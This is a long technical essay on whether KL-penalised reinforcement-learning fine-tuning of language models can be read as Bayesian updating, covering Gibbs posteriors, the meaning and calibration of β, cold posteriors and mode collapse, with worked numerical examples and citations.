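This loss favours the larger σ for any data except zeros, so someone who treated the Gibbs posterior as a belief would know today which way tomorrow's measurements would move it. They would sell a bet on σ = 10 at even odds, knowing that they would be willing to buy it back tomorrow at a higher price. Bayesian beliefs can't behave like this, because the posterior, averaged over the data a person expects, equals the prior. Yet the update is coherent in Bissiri and colleagues' sense. McAlinn and Takanashi point out that coherence across batches differs from dynamic consistency, which requires that plans made before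 the evidence arrives still look best afterwards.

Their check is a little too strict, however. It requires the total to be the same for every hypothesis, but the theorem allows a term c(x) that depends only on the data, and such a term can make the totals unequal even when the posterior is Bayesian. The check should be whether some positive weighting of the possible data makes the totals equal. The normal example fails this version too. As σ grows, exp(−y²/(2σ²)) rises for every y except zero, so the total rises however we weight the data.

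Passing the check shows that a likelihood exists, but that likelihood may not be believable. Martin and Syring discuss a medical problem in which researchers want to find the smallest change in a measurement, such as blood pressure, that patients would recognise as an improvement. The data are each patient's measured change and the patient's own report of whether the treatment worked. A proposed cut-off for the change has a loss of 1 for each patient it misclassifies and 0 for every other patient. Martin and Syring say that no plausible model of the data has this loss as its negative log-likelihood.

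The Gibbs posterior is formally a belief posterior here, but it requires a model that hardly anyone would believe. For any patient and any cut-off, one of the two possible reports has a loss of 0 and the other a loss of 1, so exp(−η × loss) summed over the two reports is always 1 + exp(−η). With η = 1, each report agrees with the cut-off 73% of the time under the resulting likelihood, whether the patient's blood pressure fell by just more than the cut-off or by an enormous amount.

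### Why an invented observation always passes

The theorem and control as inference are both correct, though they seem to conflict. Control as inference turns any reward with an upper limit into a proper likelihood by inventing the yes-or-no variable "optimal". The check needs a list of possible observations and a loss for each. In the normal example, a measurement can be any number and the formula gives a loss for every number, so there is nothing left to adjust. A reward gives a loss only for "yes", so whoever invents the variable can assign all the remaining probability to "no", which makes the total 1 for every answer.

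In the three-answer example, the probabilities after observing "no" depend on the constant the developer subtracts from every reward before exponentiating. Subtracting 2 would give A, B and C probabilities of 83%, 17% and 0%, while subtracting 5 would give 70%, 20% and 10%. The target after "yes" is the same in both cases. Nobody ever observes "no", so nothing in training could show which constant is right.

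The same trick lets the normal example pass the check. If we treat the ten measurements as fixed and invent a variable called "fits" that is "yes" with probability exp(−loss), then applying Bayes' rule to a "yes" gives odds of 141 to 1 in favour of σ = 10, the same wrong answer as before. The measurements are no longer data and only help to define "fits". So the check is meaningful only when something other than the analyst's convenience determines the possible observations.

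In fine-tuning, people's comparisons can do this. Suppose a person compares answer y with a fixed reference answer, so that y either wins or loses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of winning are exp(r(y) − r_ref). If the loss for a win is −r(y), then the loss for a defeat has to be −r_ref, and with η = 1 the total is

exp(r(y)) + exp(r_ref)

This total is larger for answers with higher rewards, and no weighting of the two outcomes makes it constant, so the exponentiated reward fails the check. Dividing by the total gives the logistic function of r(y) − r_ref, which is the likelihood that Wang and colleagues proposed. The developer who exponentiates the raw reward leaves out a term that depends on the hypothesis, just as the loss in the normal example leaves out n log σ.

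### The base model as a default rule

A Gibbs posterior that isn't a belief posterior can still be a sensible decision. In McAlinn and Takanashi's account, the decision-maker picks the rule q that minimises

expected loss under q + (1/η) × D(q, default rule)

where D measures the cost of leaving the default. If the loss is −r, η is 1/β and D is the KL divergence, this is −J(π), so minimising it is the same as maximising the fine-tuning objective.

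The base model π0 then becomes a default rule, and we don't have to explain what its probability of 0.7 for A is a belief about. This fits the history better than the belief reading does, since developers chose the base model as a starting point for its fluent text. According to Martin and Syring, machine-learning researchers often already treat Gibbs posteriors this way, as a method of drawing random settings that tend to have low error.

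McAlinn and Takanashi give four axioms for preferences between such rules:

1. The preferences rank all rules consistently and without sudden jumps.
2. Lower expected loss is better, other things being equal.
3. Updating on two independent batches in turn gives the same preferences as updating on both at once.
4. If a problem splits into two unrelated parts, with independent defaults and losses that add, the best rule handles each part independently. This is *separability*.

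They also assume that preferences take the form of an expected loss plus a penalty for leaving the default, and that the penalty is an *f-divergence*, one of a broad class of measures based on the ratio of two distributions' probabilities. From these assumptions they conclude that D must be the KL divergence, up to a constant that η can absorb.

Much of the conclusion comes from the assumption about form. Anyone who accepts that assumption has already agreed that moving away from the base model should be penalized. The axioms can help in choosing a penalty, but they don't justify having one.

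The proof also has a gap. McAlinn and Takanashi show that under separability the penalty for two independent parts must be the sum of the penalties for each. They then claim that KL(q, default) is the only f-divergence with this property, but the reversed divergence, KL(default, q), has it too, because the logarithm of a product is a sum whichever distribution we average over. Their conclusion still holds, because separability also requires the best rule to treat the parts independently, and KL(default, q) violates that requirement.

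For example, suppose a user asks two unrelated questions in one prompt, each with possible answers A, B and C and the usual base probabilities and rewards. With β = 1 and the reversed penalty, the best model answers C to the first question 92% of the time when it answers C to the second, but 17% of the time when it answers A to the second. With the usual penalty, it answers C to the first question 37% of the time in both cases.

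Separability seems very reasonable here. Nobody wants a model's advice about a recipe to depend on what it has just written about the capital of France. Unrelated questions in *separate* prompts are a weaker argument for KL, because developers compute the penalty for each prompt and then average. Any penalty they applied this way would keep the prompts apart in the ideal model. (A real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on one can change its answers to another.)

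Separability is much less plausible for several answers to one prompt. If someone asks for ten ideas for a birthday present, the value of the second idea depends on whether it repeats the first. The losses don't add, so the axiom doesn't apply. McAlinn and Takanashi themselves warn that KL has no special justification where there are global constraints, rankings or other interactions between the parts. The target distribution doesn't produce especially varied lists either. In the three-answer example, two independent draws from it are the same 34% of the time.

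Under the decision reading, some of the usual Bayesian conclusions no longer hold. In the comparison with variational inference, Z corresponded to the evidence, which statisticians use to judge how well data support a model. But adding 5 to every score from one reward model raises log Z by 5 when β = 1 and leaves the best language model unchanged, so we can't use log Z to judge which of two reward models has more support. McAlinn and Takanashi recommend comparing predictions on new data instead. For reward models, this could mean comparing how well they predict people's new choices.

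Without a likelihood, developers are free to choose a default that would make a strange prior. Lambert reports that regularisation is returning in systems that make heavy use of tools, but that it now limits drift from the distribution that produced the training samples instead of from a fixed reference model. A recent version of the model is a good default for preventing sudden changes, but it would be an odd prior because it already reflects earlier training on the same kind of reward, and updating it on the same scores would count them twice.

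Fan (2026) still uses the Bayesian vocabulary in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, calling the target a Gibbs posterior and exp(r(y)/β) a "pseudo-likelihood", which is a fair name. Fan also shows that developers can aim at the same target by training a model to imitate the base model's answers, with each answer weighted by exp(r(y)/β). Like Hwang and colleagues' sampling method, this needs only the formula for π*.

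### Whether to choose at random

If the target is a decision, it is an unusual one because it involves choosing at random between answers that the developer doesn't consider equally good. Expected-utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, gives no reason to do this. Under its *independence* axiom, someone who prefers one option to another should still prefer it after both are mixed with the same third option at the same odds. With the theory's other axioms, this implies that the value of a randomised rule is the average value of its outcomes. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so always choosing the best option is at least as good as any mixture.

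McAlinn and Takanashi conclude that a Gibbs posterior that spreads its probability over unequal options can be uniquely best only for someone whose preferences violate this theory. The KL-penalised objective violates it. With β = 1, always answering C scores −0.30, which is better than the −0.36 for always answering A. By independence, tossing a coin between them should be no better than always answering C, but the coin toss scores 0.36.

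Such preferences aren't necessarily foolish. McAlinn and Takanashi relate them to economists' models of people who doubt their own probabilities or find information costly. But randomising then needs a separate justification, which the formula doesn't provide.

Readers raised a similar objection in 2022, when Korbak and colleagues' argument appeared on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. "The optimal action is not random," one commenter wrote, and a model should usually give the output that looks best given its beliefs. Staying close to the original distribution of web text felt to them like "more of a hack", and they thought someone who wants ten varied answers should reward variety directly. They still found the penalty useful in practice because it keeps the model exploring and slows its changes enough for the reward model to keep up.

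Korbak replied that web text may already be roughly in line with what people want. If so, the reward model only has to judge text that resembles web text, which is easier than judging every possible string. He added that, as a Bayesian, you "shouldn't trust your reward model blindly". This is a good reason to stay near the base model, but it applies equally if the base model is only a default.

Another commenter defended the conditional reading more directly. They argued that someone who wants a model that predicts the world has a principled reason to stay close to existing data, because human feedback then only selects which of the predictor's conditional distributions to use. Someone later suggested in reply that the disagreement was mostly about whether people want a language model to make decisions or to model some distribution over texts.

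That seems right, and McAlinn and Takanashi's distinction helps identify what each side still has to show. For a decision-maker, the target is a decision posterior, and someone has to explain why a decision-maker should choose at random. It is reasonable for a predictor to spread probability over several outcomes, since a forecaster who always gave the most likely weather a probability of 100% would be a bad forecaster. But a predictor's update has to be a change of belief, which requires a real likelihood, and the exponential of an ordinary reward-model score generally isn't one.

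The argument continued that December in the comments on Buck's *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”* (2022), where Buck wrote that RL with a KL penalty seemed "kind of unprincipled". The commenter LawrenceC answered that the penalty is a way of encoding that "the base policy is relatively reasonable", which is very close to calling the base model a default rule.

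LawrenceC also gave an example in which the default offers little protection. A base model assigns equal probability to a million ordinary sentences, with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 100, and to one nonsensical sentence that the reward model mistakenly scores at 100,000. Conditioning on a reward above 99 produces the bad sentence only about one time in 10,000, because all rewards above the threshold count equally. With the exponentiated reward, β has to be about 7,200 to reduce the bad sentence's probability to one half. At that value, the best ordinary sentence is only 1.4% more probable than the worst, so the training has almost no useful effect.

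## The freedom to choose β

A doctor who uses Bayes' rule has no equivalent of β to adjust. Suppose a positive disease test multiplies the odds of illness by 18. Lowering β from 1 to 0.5 squares the likelihood, and squaring the doctor's ratio would count the same result twice. Squaring the ratios for positive and negative results would be right only for a better test, one that detects 98.9% of ill patients and gives a false alarm for 0.3% of healthy ones. The scale of a likelihood is therefore a factual claim about how good the evidence is, and trying the original test on more patients would show that the squared ratios are wrong.

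When statisticians leave a scale open, such as the typical size of a measurement error, they give it a prior and learn about it from the data, since widely scattered measurements suggest large errors. McAlinn and Takanashi contrast this with updating on a loss, where no probability model determines the scale η and it becomes part of the decision-maker's preferences. In fine-tuning, η is 1/β.

### What a value of β means

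The formula for the target distribution contains β only in the ratio r(y)/β. If a developer multiplies every reward by ten and β by ten, the target stays the same. Knowing that a team used β = 0.1 therefore tells us little unless we also know the units of its rewards. With the rewards held at 0, 1 and 2, the choice of β makes an enormous difference:

| β | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from base model |
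| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.253 | 0.209 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.353 | 0.274 | 0.373 | 1.02 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.092 | 0.193 | 0.715 | 1.62 | 1.21 |
| 0.1 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

Developers fit rewards using a model of human choice, which gives the rewards natural units. If the rewards stay in those units, β = 1 corresponds to one round in which people pick answers from very large batches, and β = 0.05 corresponds to twenty rounds. One round multiplies the odds of C against A by 7.4, while twenty rounds multiply them by about 2 × 10¹⁷.

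Twenty people might really agree on an answer, but a reward model is a single estimate of what people would choose, and its errors are the same in every round. If it overrates an answer by 0.1, one round inflates that answer's odds by 11%, and twenty rounds inflate them more than sevenfold. This is close to the doctor's mistake of entering one result many times.

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, describe the target as a pooling of two opinions. One is the base model's distribution, with weight 1. The other is the distribution of the choices people would make if they saw each answer once, with weight 1/β. At β = 0.05, the human choices get twenty times the weight of the base model. This gives β a clear role, but someone still has to decide how much weight each opinion deserves.

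Many training programs rescale the rewards, and then β no longer counts rounds. Ziegler and colleagues divided their rewards by the standard deviation of the reward on the base model's outputs. In the three-answer example, the standard deviation is 0.66, so dividing by it raises C's probability at β = 1 from 37% to 56%. A developer who records the standard deviation can convert β back. Without that record, the β of 0.03 that Ziegler and colleagues used for summaries of Reddit posts could stand for 17 rounds if the standard deviation was 2, or 67 if it was 0.5.

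GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm that Hwang and colleagues used for comparison, makes the conversion much harder. It generates a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Vojnovic and Yun point out that multiplying all the rewards by a constant therefore has no effect, and that in groups of two the algorithm depends only on which answer scored higher.

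Suppose a program marks each answer as a pass or a fail, and the groups are large. On a prompt where the model passes half the time, the rescaled rewards for passing and failing differ by 2. On a prompt where it passes 1% of the time, they differ by 10. A single β therefore stands for different amounts of evidence on different prompts, and the amounts change as the model improves. (Vojnovic and Yun also show that GRPO's penalty behaves like the reversed divergence, KL(π0, π), so the algorithm doesn't aim at π* in any case.)

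### How developers set β

Ziegler and colleagues noticed that models trained with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended up at quite different distances from the base model, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a distance and let a feedback controller adjust β during training:

e = [KL(π, π0) − target] / target, limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2

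new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × e)

If the target is 10 and the current divergence is 11, β rises by 1%. At 12 or above, β rises by 2%, the most the rule allows in one step, so doubling it takes about 35 steps. When the divergence is below the target, β falls in the same way. The target was 10 nats for positive sentiment and 6 for vivid description (a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). For summaries, β was fixed at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

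Lambert traces the idea to an early version of PPO, which doubled or halved β to stay near a target, and says practitioners later returned to a small fixed β or, in many recipes, used none. Lambert reports a value of 0.05 in open-instruct, a public collection of training code. Vojnovic and Yun cite a default of 0.04 for GRPO in TRL, a widely used training library.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, chose β by asking people to rate the outputs of models trained with different values. The best values were around 0.01 and 0.02, while 0 and 2 both did poorly. If their rewards were on the scale of the choice model, the best values correspond to 50 to 100 rounds of selection. This is good evidence that some penalty helped and that a large one hurt, but it doesn't support β = 1, the one value with a simple Bayesian meaning.

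Some recent papers still use a controller to adjust β during training. *Pixelis* (2026), which trains a model to reason about images, uses one to hold the divergence near 0.15 nats per token, letting β range from 0.001 to 100. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trains a student model on the changes that reinforcement learning made to a teacher. Those changes reflect the teacher's reward divided by the teacher's own β, and nobody can observe the units. The paper describes the student's coefficient and the teacher's reward as "two scales with no a priori conversion", so it too adjusts the coefficient during training, based on the average reward. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) goes further and sets β separately for each training example.

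These are reasonable ways to control a training run, but a β that responds to the result can't be part of a likelihood. Suppose a doctor decides in advance that every positive test should move the probabilities by the same KL divergence, 0.48 nats, and adjusts the error rates assumed for the test until it does. The doctor will then conclude that the chance of illness after a positive result is 27%, whether the test is excellent or nearly worthless. A controller does the same with rewards. If it reaches its target, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 lead to the same distribution as rewards of 0, 0.01 and 0.02, although the second set is almost no evidence.

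The controller also makes the likelihood depend on the prior, as the reversed penalty does. In the three-answer example, a target of 0.335 nats gives β = 1. If the base model had given each answer a probability of one third, the same target would require β = 0.86, and the likelihood ratio of C to A would be 10.2 instead of 7.4.

### A limit on the distance

There is another way to understand β that makes sense of the controller and needs no prior or likelihood. Suppose developers want the highest expected reward from a model that stays within some distance K of the base model:

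maximise E[r(y)] subject to KL(π, π0) ≤ K

The solution is the target distribution π* for whichever β makes KL(π*, π0) equal to K. Any other model within the limit has a score J no higher than that of π* and a penalty no larger, so its expected reward can't be higher.

In this problem β is a *Lagrange multiplier*, the rate at which the best expected reward rises, per nat, as developers allow more divergence. With a limit of 1.21 nats in the three-answer example, β is 0.5, so raising the limit by 0.01 would raise the best expected reward by about 0.005. With a limit of 2.31 nats the model can always answer C, so β is zero because raising the limit further would not increase the reward.

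Ziegler and colleagues seem to have thought of the penalty this way. They introduced the formula for π* as the best model under "a constraint on the KL divergence", and their controller adjusts β to meet a chosen limit. A fixed β is also consistent with this reading. If the limit applies to the average divergence over all prompts, the solution has the same β for every prompt, and the model diverges most on the prompts where doing so increases the reward most.

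Developers still have to choose K, but they can do so without knowing the units of the reward, and they can look for the point where the reward model becomes unreliable. In Ziegler and colleagues' test with a sentiment classifier, models that moved further from the base model earned more reward and wrote less natural text. People can judge when text is too unnatural, but it is hard to see what they could inspect to decide how many rounds of imaginary selection to apply.

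A limit on KL divergence is a fairly crude safeguard. With a limit of 6 nats on a prompt, a model can raise the probability of an answer from one in a million under the base model to 48%. If the reward model overrates that answer, the limit won't prevent the damage. Developers who worry about rare, overrated answers have a reason to prefer another measure of distance, and the constraint reading doesn't explain why they should use KL.

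### Calibrating η

Statisticians who update on losses face the same choice and have developed several methods for making it. Martin and Syring explain that multiplying a loss by a positive number doesn't change the value that minimises its average, so the definition of the unknown quantity doesn't fix the scale η. They argue that the data carry no direct information about η either, so ordinary Bayesian updating can't determine it.

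Lyddon, Holmes and Walker (2017), in *General Bayesian Updating and the Loss-Likelihood Bootstrap*, match η to the amount of information in the data. Suppose a statistician wants to know the mean of some quantity and uses the squared error as the loss. The *loss-likelihood bootstrap* gives each measurement a random weight, finds the value with the lowest weighted loss, and repeats this many times. The spread of the resulting values shows how uncertain the estimate is. The statistician then picks the η that makes the Gibbs posterior equally informative when the sample is large. With one unknown the formula is

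η = J / I

where J is the average curvature of the loss at its minimum and I is the average squared slope there. For squared error, J is 2 and I is 4σ², where σ² is the variance of the measurements, so η is 1/(2σ²). With this η, exp(−η × loss) is proportional to the normal likelihood with variance σ². Switching from metres to centimetres multiplies the loss by 10,000 and divides η by 10,000, so the posterior doesn't depend on the units.

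This method guarantees the right amount of information in large samples, and it reduces to ordinary Bayes when the loss is the negative log-likelihood of a correct model. But with several unknowns, a single number η often can't give the right uncertainty for all of them. *Location–Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors* (2025) gives the condition under which it can, and proposes correcting the posterior draws instead. In large samples, the corrected result doesn't depend on the initial η.

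*SafeBayes* addresses a different worry, that the statistician's model may be wrong. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, generated data in which about half the points lay exactly at the origin and the rest were scattered around a flat line. They fitted polynomials of degree up to 50, using a model that wrongly assumed equal noise everywhere. The flat line was the correct answer, but after 100 points the ordinary posterior still produced a wiggly curve and predicted badly. With η at about 0.4, it predicted very well.

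To find such a value, SafeBayes goes through the data in order. For each candidate η, it computes the expected log loss on the next point when a hypothesis is drawn at random from the Gibbs posterior based on the earlier points. It picks the η with the lowest total. The random draw matters because when Grünwald and van Ommen instead averaged the hypotheses' predictions before scoring them, as ordinary Bayesian methods do, the chosen η stayed close to 1 and the problem remained.

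According to the theorem behind SafeBayes, the posterior, averaged over all stages of updating, concentrates on the hypothesis closest to the truth in KL divergence as data accumulate. The theorem requires that the prior give enough probability to hypotheses near the best one, and that there be a bound on how much two hypotheses can disagree about the probability of any outcome. Grünwald and van Ommen concede that the second condition is strong.

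Martin and Syring prefer to choose η so that a range with 95% posterior probability contains the right value in about 95% of repeated studies. Their algorithm draws 200 to 300 new samples from the original data, computes a posterior for each, and adjusts η until the ranges contain the original estimate 95% of the time. In a test with 400 simulated datasets of 50 points each, the ranges for two unknowns contained the true values 92.5% and 94.5% of the time. They warn that an η that works for 95% ranges may not work for other ranges or sample sizes.

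Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, compared this algorithm with SafeBayes, the loss-likelihood bootstrap and a fourth method. It tended to come closest to the stated coverage, although in some examples the model was too badly wrong for any of the four to succeed. The result is useful but unsurprising, because only this algorithm was designed to achieve coverage. The algorithm is also slow, and Sugasawa (2026), in *Fast Calibration of Generalized Posteriors via Dirichlet Reweighting*, speeds it up by reusing posterior samples. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) instead uses held-out data to compute a posterior for η itself.

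These methods are all hard to apply to fine-tuning because they need many observations of one unknown quantity, whereas a reward model gives each answer a single score. If we treat the scores in the three-answer example as exact, C is certainly best. A developer could instead resample people's comparisons, retrain the reward model each time, and count how often C ranks first. This would measure a real uncertainty, but the uncertainty would shrink as comparisons accumulated, so β would fall towards zero and the base model would lose its influence. Developers who want the penalty to keep text fluent would not want it to vanish because they had collected more comparisons.

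Judging η by its predictions carries over to β more easily. Developers could show people large batches of the base model's answers and find the β whose target best predicts which answers they pick. If the choice model is right and the rewards keep its scale, the result will be β = 1. This value would be principled, but it is 50 to 100 times the values that Ouyang and colleagues found best, assuming their rewards kept the same scale. A model that reproduces what people pick from a batch of the base model's answers isn't necessarily the model whose own answers they like most.

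### Cold posteriors

Statisticians who distrust their models usually give the evidence less weight, as in SafeBayes, whereas fine-tuning with a small β gives it more. Giving the evidence more weight also improves Bayesian neural networks in one well-known case, but there, unlike in fine-tuning, the likelihood fixes the scale of the evidence.

A *Bayesian neural network* starts from a prior over its weights, updates it on labelled examples, and averages the predictions of many networks drawn from the posterior. The likelihood is the probability that a network gives to the correct labels, so Bayes' rule leaves nothing to tune. Wenzel and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, introduced a temperature T anyway and drew networks from

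p(w | data) ∝ [p(data | w) × p(w)]^(1/T)

Setting T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior. A *cold posterior* has T below 1, which makes it narrower. With T = 0.1, each example counts ten times and the prior is raised to the tenth power.

Wenzel et al. (2020) tested this with a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, taking care to sample accurately from the posterior. At temperature T = 1, which leaves the posterior unchanged, the averaged predictions were worse than those of a single network trained normally. Temperatures far below 1 improved them significantly. They asked why anyone should seek better approximations to the posterior if the posterior itself predicts poorly.

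This cold posterior effect worried researchers because the theory had predicted that T = 1 would work best. If the prior and the likelihood are right, no other temperature should do better on average, so the result suggested a fault in one of them or in the sampling. The best β that Ouyang and colleagues found doesn't count against the Bayesian reading of fine-tuning, because that reading doesn't predict any particular β. In this respect, it does worse on the exclusion test than the theory that predicted T = 1.

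The comparison isn't exact, because T sharpens both the prior and the likelihood, while β affects only the likelihood. But Ziegler and colleagues also sharpened their prior before fine-tuning, by altering the base model to sample at a temperature of 0.7, or 0.5 for news summaries. If A, B and C were single tokens, a temperature of 0.5 would change their base probabilities from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02.

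Researchers have proposed several explanations for the effect. Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, found that Bayesian networks performed nearly optimally without cooling, and that cooling could hurt. They attributed most of the effect to *data augmentation*, which means training on altered copies of each picture, such as mirror images. The usual likelihood doesn't describe those copies properly. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) reports that accounting for augmentation doesn't entirely remove the effect in some models, and that priors which allow occasional very large weights reduce it.

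*Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Adlam, Snoek and Smith, 2020) attributes the cold posterior effect to assumptions about the labels. Common priors imply that many labels are close to random, but the labels in benchmarks like CIFAR-10 are so reliable that we would expect to learn almost nothing new if a second person labelled the same pictures. Cooling treats the labels as more reliable, so it may express researchers' beliefs better than the official prior does. For Gaussian process regression, a simpler kind of model, the paper shows that every temperature is equivalent to ordinary Bayes with a different prior. Adlam and colleagues found no such direct equivalence for classification.

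*Priors Matter* (2025) discusses a related explanation by Laurence Aitchison, based on how people curate datasets. Suppose a picture enters the dataset only if five people independently give it the same label. The probability that all five choose a given label is the fifth power of the probability that one does, so raising the likelihood to the fifth power is correct. This is the best precedent for a small β, because it has the same form as counting rounds of human selection. But here five people actually looked at the picture, and the number five comes from the procedure for building the dataset rather than from tuning to improve the results.

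More recent work has mostly tried to replace the temperature with better assumptions. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Zhang, 2024) argues that the effect appears only when the ordinary posterior underfits, meaning that it fits even the training data too loosely. It also shows that a tempered posterior can be an ordinary posterior for some other likelihood and prior. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (Marek et al., 2024) introduces a prior that favours confident predictions and comes close to the performance of a cold posterior without cooling. If that result holds more widely, researchers were using the temperature in place of a prior they could have stated openly.

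The effect also appears outside image classification. *Priors Matter* tested agents that learn small video games and use Bayesian networks to decide when to explore. Over 50 runs at each of five temperatures, colder posteriors gave clearly better scores, even though cooling understates the uncertainty that is supposed to guide exploration. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (November 2026) was still examining how far the choice of prior accounts for the effect.

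## What the Bayesian reading predicts about fine-tuned models

Korbak and colleagues thought the KL penalty helps explain why fine-tuned models stay varied. We can check this with a short calculation. Dividing one answer's probability under the target distribution by another's removes Z, and taking logarithms gives

log[π\*(y1)/π\*(y2)] = log[π0(y1)/π0(y2)] + [r(y1) − r(y2)]/β

In the three-answer example, the base model makes C one seventh as likely as A, which contributes −1.95 to the log odds of C over A. With β = 1 the reward gap contributes 2, so C is slightly more probable. The two answers are equally probable at β = 1.03, and A is more probable at any higher β.

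*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to two answers that are equally probable under the base model and whose rewards differ by 0.1. With β = 0.001, a value the paper describes as common, the better answer is e¹⁰⁰ (about 2.7 × 10⁴³) times as probable as the other. Sampling from this target would almost never produce the second answer, although it is almost as good.

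The penalty does not rule out collapse, though some researchers still argue that it does. For example, *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the best model assigns a nonzero probability to every answer the base model can give. But a probability of one in 10⁴³ is nonzero, and an answer that unlikely would almost never be sampled.

The example is rather extreme, since with β = 0.05 the same reward gap gives odds of only 7 to 1. It also assumes equal base probabilities, which long answers seldom have. If two 1,000-token answers differ in log-probability by an average of 0.1 per token, one is already e¹⁰⁰ times as likely as the other under the base model. So a small β doesn't always make the reward decisive. But the target can easily put nearly all its probability on one answer, so the penalty doesn't guarantee variety.

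### Making good answers equally probable

When two answers have the same reward, the second term of the formula is zero, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the base model, whatever β is. If one correct proof is 15 times as likely as another under the base model, it is also 15 times as likely under the target. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure too, because they want every high-reward answer to have a high probability. By a less demanding standard it is a success, because the target keeps all of the base model's variety among correct answers.

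They propose a fix that follows directly from the formula. The developer picks a threshold for a good answer and finds the good answer z that the base model considers most probable. Every good answer y then gets a new reward:

r(z) + β × [log π0(z) − log π0(y)]

The correction gives rarer answers a larger reward, just enough to cancel their lower base probability. In the three-answer example with a threshold of 1, B and C are good, and B is more probable than C. With β = 1, B keeps its reward of 1, C's reward falls from 2 to 1.69, and the target probabilities of A, B and C become 0.39, 0.30 and 0.30. With β = 0.1, B and C each have a probability of almost exactly one half.

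GX-Chen and colleagues tested this on a 1.7-billion-weight chat model, using a reward model to supply the scores. A separate reward model rated the new method's answers at 1.45, against 1.32 for GRPO. The new method produced an average of 4.14 distinctly different answers, against 3.96 for GRPO and 4.01 for the base model. These gaps are no larger than the uncertainty in the measurements. A version with the reversed penalty did better on both measures, with a rating of 1.60 and an average of 4.62 different answers. In a search for drug-like molecules, the method found 4% more high-scoring molecules than a standard algorithm on each of two tasks, while broader measures of chemical variety hardly changed.

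The evidence for the method is modest, but the calculation behind it doesn't depend on these experiments, and it shows that aiming at π* is not enough to keep a model varied. GX-Chen and colleagues reached that result by examining what the target looks like, as Korbak and colleagues had recommended, without needing to treat it as a posterior. The fix would be strange if the target were a posterior, because the new reward contains −β log π0(y), and exponentiating it divides the prior out again for every good answer.

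### Many attempts at one problem

Suppose a program marks each answer as correct or incorrect, with rewards of 1 and 0. The target then raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. So a model that matched the target would be more likely than the base model to solve a problem at least once in k attempts, for every k. If the base model solves a problem 1% of the time, it has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. The target with β = 1 has a 93% chance.

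Nobody designed the reading to have this consequence, and it often seems to be false. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) cites several studies in which training on checkable tasks made a single attempt more accurate but made a large number of attempts less likely to include a success, sometimes less likely than with the base model. These results don't cleanly refute the reading, because researchers usually measure success on new problems and some developers train without the penalty.

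An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues avoids both difficulties. They trained a 3-billion-weight model to produce 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either, so the target keeps the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s. But all but one of the runs with the ordinary penalty ended up producing only one number. Most settled on 1, which the base model preferred, and this might be a fair approximation of the target if the preference was strong. The runs that settled on 2 moved away from the target, so the target can't explain them.

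Variational inference offers an explanation for the loss of variety in reasoning models. Training minimises KL(π, π*), which heavily penalises a model for giving answers that are very improbable under the target but penalises it much less for leaving out answers that the target includes. Variational approximations therefore tend to be too narrow. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) attributes the loss of variety to this property. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that a sufficiently flexible model can match the target whichever direction of the divergence is minimised, so the direction should matter less than the target's shape.

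Dymetman's toy example has a model that isn't flexible enough. It writes sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence passes if the first symbol equals the last. The base model passes about 35% of the time. The trained model chooses its third symbol by looking only at the second, so it can't copy the first symbol directly. It can pass reliably only by limiting itself to a few sequences, and it does this more as β falls:

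| β | Most probable sequences after training |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 000 (37%), with the rest spread over about 19 sequences |
| 0.2 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 000 (99.6%) |

Nine sequences pass, and the base model conditioned on passing gives six of them a combined probability of about 49%. The trained model has collapsed and no longer produces these six. Dymetman points out that the same kind of model can come much closer to the conditioned distribution, but the version that best covers the passing sequences passes only 39% of the time. A developer who wants correct answers would surely prefer the collapsed model.

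The Bayesian vocabulary does help explain one way training can fail. People who knew the literature on variational inference had a reason to expect trained models to be narrower than their targets. But this explains why models lose variety, whereas Korbak and colleagues used the Bayesian reading to explain why they keep it.

### Methods built on an explicit target

If the direction of the divergence causes the trouble, developers can keep the target and change the divergence. This requires treating the two as separate choices, so the resulting methods are a fair test of how useful that separation is.

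*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2021) introduced Generative Distributional Control, which sets requirements on the model's whole output distribution. Suppose the model must answer C half the time. The distribution π* that meets this requirement and stays closest to the base model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.389, 0.111 and 0.5. The method minimises KL(π*, π), which penalises the model for leaving answers out. When the target was for half of all biographies to be about women, training raised the share from about 7% to about 37%.

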